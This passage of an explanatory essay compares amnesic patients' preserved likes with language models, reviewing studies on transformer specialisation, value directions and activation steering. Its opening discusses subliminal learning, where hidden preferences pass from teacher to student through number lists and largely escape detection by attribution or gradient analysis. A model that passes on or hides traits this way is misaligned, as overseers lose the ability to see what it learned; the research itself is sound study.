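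Hadley and Gultepe tried to read the hidden signal from the lists by running them through the original model. They found nothing about the animal in the activations. For lists from steered teachers, the gradients pointed slightly towards the right animal's steering vector. This alignment was clear in Gemma and less so in Llama. The gradients showed nothing useful for lists from prompted teachers, and prompting is how most researchers produce subliminal learning. Hadley and Gultepe already had the animals' vectors for comparison, and they doubt that they would have recognised the signal without them.

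The explanation lies partly in the teacher's prompt, which attribution cannot supply because it was never part of the student's training data.

In the photograph study, the experimenters' record showed both the source of the preference and the reason for it. Someone who knew only which man a patient preferred could also have guessed that the patient had heard something good about him. GPT-5 made the same kind of guess about the cat-loving model, but its guess was wrong.

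An outsider can also guess wrongly about the source of a patient's preference. In the first experiment with the same group, patients came to prefer certain melodies because they had heard them before. A stranger might have supposed that someone had praised those melodies, and would have needed the experimenters' list of what they had played to learn otherwise.

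## Do models have separate systems for facts and for likes?

The usual explanation of the photograph study is that illness damaged the brain system that stores facts but spared another that attaches good or bad feelings to people and things. If language models also had two such systems, a model could in principle lose every fact it had learned about a man and still favour him.

### Three patients with different injuries

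Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported the best-known evidence for two systems in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge* (1995). Their patients saw pictures and heard sounds, some of which were paired with a stimulus that provokes a bodily reaction. Healthy people normally learn to react to the paired pictures and sounds alone, and they can also say which ones were paired.

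A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, but not to the hippocampus, learned which pictures and sounds came with the stimulus but never developed a bodily reaction to them. A patient with damage only to the hippocampus developed the reaction but did not learn the pairings. A patient with damage to both structures did neither.

The hippocampal patient alone would be weak evidence for separate systems, because facts may be harder to learn than reactions, and any brain injury might take away the harder ability first. The amygdala patient makes that explanation unlikely, because this patient learned the facts but not the reactions. Psychologists call this two-way pattern a double dissociation. Here it depends on one person with each injury, so the result could be misleading if either patient was unusual.

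Boswell doesn't fit the pattern well. He had damage to the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides, like the patient who learned neither facts nor reactions, yet he came to favour people who had treated him kindly. A bodily reaction to a picture may depend on the amygdala, while a liking for someone may form elsewhere after several real encounters. But Todorov and Olson's patients didn't form likes for faces when their damage included the amygdala and temporal pole. The double dissociation is therefore stronger evidence that facts are separate from conditioned reactions than that facts are separate from likes.

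### Objections to the two-system explanation

Some experiments suggest that people need the hippocampus to learn what is valuable. Palombo, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal contributions to value-based learning*, showed people pictures of game players in differently patterned jumpsuits and asked whether each player would win money. Some players won 75% of the time and others lost 75% of the time, so people could learn from the results who tended to win. In healthy adults, the hippocampus and a reward area deeper in the brain were active during this learning. Patients with amnesia did not learn who tended to win, even when their damage seemed to be limited to the hippocampus.

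Earlier results were mixed. Palombo and colleagues cite studies in which amnesic patients learned normally by trial and error when nothing of value was at stake. In another experiment, the reward was the sound of coins in a tip jar, and patients had trouble learning which ice cream Mr. Potato Head characters preferred. But the right answer in that experiment depended on combinations of facial features, which amnesic patients find hard to learn even without a reward.

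The jumpsuit task avoids that problem, but it scored answers to "Does the man win money?", which is a question about a fact. A patient could fail to answer it and still like the winners better, so the result is weaker evidence about likes than about predictions. The result still counts against a simple division in which the hippocampus handles facts and has no part in learning about rewards.

A more radical objection is that people have only one memory system, and that some tests need less of it than others. Suppose a biography gives 20 reasons to like a man, and an injury erases each reason with a probability of 0.9. The patient will remember two of them on average, but the chance that at least one remains is

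1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

So the patient would usually still have a reason to prefer the good man, even without a separate system for likes. If the injury erased each reason with a probability of 0.99, the chance of still having one would fall to 18%. The single-system account is plausible for patients who have lost most of the facts, but much less plausible for someone like Boswell, who seems to have lost nearly all of them.

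This account also has difficulty explaining the amygdala patient, who knew the facts but showed no reaction. A defender could reply that the injury prevented the bodily reaction rather than the learning, but that reply fails for any patient who still reacts normally to the stimulus used to teach the reaction.

### The same weights and the same rule

The two-system explanation requires separate systems for facts and likes, and damage to only one of them. An ordinary fine-tuned model seems to have neither. Training adjusts the same weights by the same rule whether a text describes a man's job or praises his character. Developers do not reserve some weights for facts and others for likes, and nothing damages the model between training and the test. A damaged memory store therefore cannot explain why a model favours the good man if it is unable to report what it read about him.

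Park (2026) argues in *Position*, a paper on what language models lack, that training a language model resembles forming a habit, because it is gradual, driven by errors and spread across the whole network. People can remember an event after a single exposure and later reconstruct it from a small reminder, whereas habits form through many small corrections and then run automatically. On Park's view, a model has only the kind of memory that amnesic patients keep.

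Language models resemble amnesic patients more in how they learn than in what they can learn. Amnesic patients can still learn habits gradually but don't pick up large numbers of facts that way, whereas language models do. When Khalifa and colleagues added labels to the training documents, a model even learned where some of its facts came from.

The same-weights argument is also incomplete, because a single learning rule doesn't prevent parts of a network from specialising. The parts of a language model are connected in different ways, so one might end up holding facts while another holds something else. Researchers have to test by experiment whether this happens.

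### Which parts learn which tasks?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Its query-key tables determine which earlier tokens to use, and its value-output tables determine what information to take from them. ("Value" here is a technical term unrelated to liking.) The feed-forward layers then process the information at each token separately.

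In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether these parts specialise. They trained a transformer with 25 million weights to memorise 196,000 sequences of random tokens, which served as arbitrary facts because no rule could predict how one continued. The model also learned to search a network of connected points in a fixed order, and the researchers tested this skill on networks it had not seen before.

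They measured memory in bits. Identifying a token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, identifying that token takes only 1 more bit, so the model has supplied the other 10. The model stored about 3.6 bits per weight, or roughly 90 million bits in total.

Peng and colleagues then froze all but one part of the model and trained that part on something new. In one experiment it learned to search the networks in a different order, and in another it memorised new sequences.

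| Part trained | Accuracy on the new search | Old sequences kept after learning the search | New sequences stored, in bits per trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key tables | about 91% | 54% | 1.54 |
| Value-output tables | about 91% | 19% | 2.30 |
| Feed-forward layers | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 |

Attention learned the search best, and the feed-forward layers learned the sequences best. Attention's advantage on the search is tiny in the table, but the feed-forward layers have nearly four times as many weights as either pair of attention tables. When the researchers trained only as many feed-forward weights as there are in one pair of attention tables, accuracy on the search fell to about 86%.

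The double dissociation that Peng and colleagues report is much weaker than the one in the patients. Every part of the model could learn both tasks to some extent, and removing any one part from the original model destroyed both abilities. The patients with a single injury lost one kind of learning and kept the other. Different parts of the transformer are better suited to different work, but it does not have one system for facts and another for skills.

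Changing the value-output tables did the most damage to the model's memory of the old sequences, although those tables were not the best place to store sequences. To find out why, the researchers reset one part of a trained model to random values, retrained the whole model on 10% of the sequences and tested it on the other 90%. When the model had only a small number of sequences to hold, retraining recovered none of its memory of the other 90% after a reset of the feed-forward layers. It recovered 42% of that memory after a reset of the query-key tables and 35% after a reset of the value-output tables. Retraining could not have taught the model sequences that it left out, so some other part must still have held them. The feed-forward layers seem to store most of the sequences, and attention seems to help the model retrieve them.

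A language model can therefore contain information that later training has made inaccessible. When the researchers mixed 1% of the old sequences into the training on the new search, the model with altered value-output tables kept 76% of its old memory instead of 19%. This qualifies the same-weights argument. Fine-tuning does not normally start with an injury, but a second round can damage what the first round taught in a way that resembles one.

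The pattern was broadly similar in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model. After learning to predict the output of computer programs, it kept 67% of its earlier correct answers to factual questions if training had changed only the query-key tables, 33% if only the value-output tables, and 7% if only the feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers could learn 92% of a set of new facts, while the query-key tables could learn only 1%.

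None of these tasks taught the models a preference. Searching a network is a skill, so its closest counterpart in amnesic patients is learning to read mirror-reversed text, not liking a man in a photograph. The experiments on sequences and searches therefore can't show whether learning from a biography to favour someone depends heavily on the same feed-forward layers that store the biography's details.

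### Adding and removing good and bad

Researchers can also look for preferences in a model's activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between many pairs of tasks. They used the choices to score how strongly each model favoured each task, then found a direction in each model's activations that predicted the scores. On tasks they had not used to find it, the predictions correlated with the scores at .87 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and .94 for Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

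This direction did more than identify the subject of a task. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the direction began to rank harmful tasks above harmless ones. They also added the direction to Gemma's activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance of Gemma choosing a given task moved between about 1% and 99%, depending on which task they added the direction to. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The method did not control Qwen's choices in this way, so even a direction that predicts preferences very well may not let researchers control them.

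Gilg and colleagues derived the direction from choices between tasks, but it also distinguished true statements from false ones in both models. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a closer connection. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported 175 statements about values and identified the main direction along which its activations varied. They then measured the positions of true and false statements about alphabetical order along this direction and along a separate direction for truth. The two sets of positions correlated at .995.

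Pushing the model along the value direction also changed its factual answers. The model defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by writing that i comes before h in the alphabet. The push left the weights unchanged, so it probably changed how the model used its knowledge of the alphabet rather than erasing that knowledge.

The direction may partly represent agreement rather than value, since a model says yes both to statements it supports and to statements it judges true. Lu and colleagues include assent in their name for the direction. However, agreement does not fully explain the results, because the push also changed choices between pairs of good and bad words, such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

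By contrast, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found in *Value Entanglement* that interfering with value improved some factual judgements. They asked models to rate sentences for grammar, morality or the price of an object mentioned in the sentence. On a scale from −10 to 10, a Qwen model rated the grammar of a correctly written sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and the grammar of one about using retirement savings to pay for clean water at 9.29. People who rated sentences for the study kept grammar and morality almost completely separate.

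Cho and colleagues then reversed the moral direction in the activations, because removing it had not worked reliably, and the ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. Similar interventions on value did not affect ratings of how large animals are, how warm American states are or how wet different kinds of weather are. So it seems possible to disturb a model's sense of good and bad without disturbing all its factual knowledge.

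These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding because the experiments used different directions and questions. Pushing a model towards saying yes can make it answer a question about alphabetical order wrongly, even if changing the moral direction doesn't alter its rating of an elephant's size. Neither experiment tested whether a model could lose information about why it had a preference.

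### Separate directions can share the same weights

A direction for liking is a pattern in the model's activations, not a learning system like the amygdala. A separate learning system for likes would have to be a part of the model that could still acquire likes after the part that acquires facts had stopped working.

A model with two weights shows the difference. Suppose it calculates one activation for liking and another for a fact:

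like = w₁ + w₂
fact = w₁ − w₂

If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 1, the activation is 4 for the liking and 2 for the fact. A researcher can set the liking to 0 while the model runs and leave the fact at 2, so the two are completely separable as directions. But if damage sets w₁ to 0, the liking drops to 1 and the fact to −1, because both depend on that weight. Training that alters w₁ to strengthen the liking would also alter the fact.

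Even a direction that changes behaviour may not be the one the model normally uses. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models moving through a maze where a strong wind sometimes carried them to a reward or a punishment. The study found a direction that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones. Adding it to a small Qwen model's activations changed 3.8% of the model's moves, compared with at most 1% for each of eight unrelated directions.

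Announcing the wind in advance had a much larger effect. News of a coming punishment changed about 41% of the moves before the wind arrived. Removing the good-bad direction hardly changed the difference between the model's responses to good and bad news, which fell from 0.313 to 0.303. It should have fallen further if the model relied on the direction to respond to the news. The direction could influence the moves, but the model mostly responded to the news by other means.

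The direction had more effect on the model's responses after reinforcement learning in the maze. Removing it at three points in the model then reduced the difference between responses to good and bad news by 19%, compared with 2% before the training. Li and colleagues ran the training only once, so the size of the change may not be typical, but the result suggests that a model can represent good and bad before its choices depend much on that representation.

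### A liking with no visible cause

The experiment most like the human cases concerns what a model keeps during a single conversation. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) made a steering vector for valence (how good or bad something is) by comparing activations for short passages about states such as contentment and relief with activations for passages about states such as dread and frustration.

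They then told a model that it was in one of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and asked it to describe its experience there. The model wrote six short passages about each place without steering. The researchers ran the finished conversation through the model again and added the steering vector only during the parts about one zone. They switched the vector off before asking the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

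The words were identical whether the steering had been positive, negative or absent. Only the cache differed, which holds stored activations so that a model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier conversation for every new token. Five of the seven models clearly tended to choose a zone after positive steering and to avoid it after negative steering. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects.

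Berg and Kaiser also checked whether the steering had changed what the models remembered about the zones. They asked each model to repeat the first passage about a zone word for word. Accuracy stayed broadly stable in five models but fell in Gemma and Mistral as the steering became stronger. Four of those five also showed a clear change in preference. The researchers compare this with the separation between factual memory and its emotional colouring in Bechara's patients.

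The comparison is reasonable, but the patients in the photograph study lost the facts and kept the liking, whereas the models' liking changed while their recall stayed the same. The models' preference also lasted only as long as the cache, because the weights had not changed.

The liking may also not have been separate from factual knowledge. In another version, the passages described visits by a woman called Maya instead of the model. Steering during Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. In a conversation that described visits by both, the steering also affected the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models mainly treated the steering as a value of the zone. This is close to storing the claim that Zone K7 is a good place, although no sentence said so.

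The effect was weak in the original version of OLMo-2-32B and grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The direction for valence was almost the same before and after this training. As in the maze experiment, the model seems to have first formed a representation of good and bad and later relied on it more.

### What would count as amnesia in a model?

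In a convincing experiment, researchers would train a model on accounts of two invented men, one good and one bad, and check that it favoured the good man and could answer questions about both. They would then alter its weights by resetting one part, erasing particular facts or training it on something else. If the model then answered questions about the men's deeds no better than a model never trained on the accounts, but still preferred the good man, the result would match the main finding from the photograph study.

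A preference for one of two men is much simpler than a biography, so it might survive only because there is less to remember. To check this, researchers should add an equally simple, neutral fact to the accounts, such as which man lives by the sea, and give it about as many sentences as the deeds. If the model lost this fact along with the deeds but still favoured the good man, a general weakening of memory would be unlikely to explain the preference. Researchers should also test for leftover knowledge by asking multiple-choice questions and measuring the probabilities the model assigns to the original sentences.

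A double dissociation would also require the reverse result, in which a different change to the weights removes the preference but leaves the model able to report that one man had saved a life and the other had abused his wife. This is difficult to test because a model that knows those facts could work out which man is nicer when asked. Asking the model to choose immediately, without written reasoning, would make that less likely but could not rule it out.

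*Value Entanglement* and the experiment with the zones come closest to this reverse result, since they changed judgements of value and left some factual knowledge intact, but they altered activations rather than weights. Peng and colleagues altered weights and made a model lose much of what it had memorised, but the model had no preference, so the experiment could not show whether one would survive the loss.

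The main test could not be used on the model that learned to favour cats from number lists, because the lists contained no reasons for liking cats that the model could later forget.
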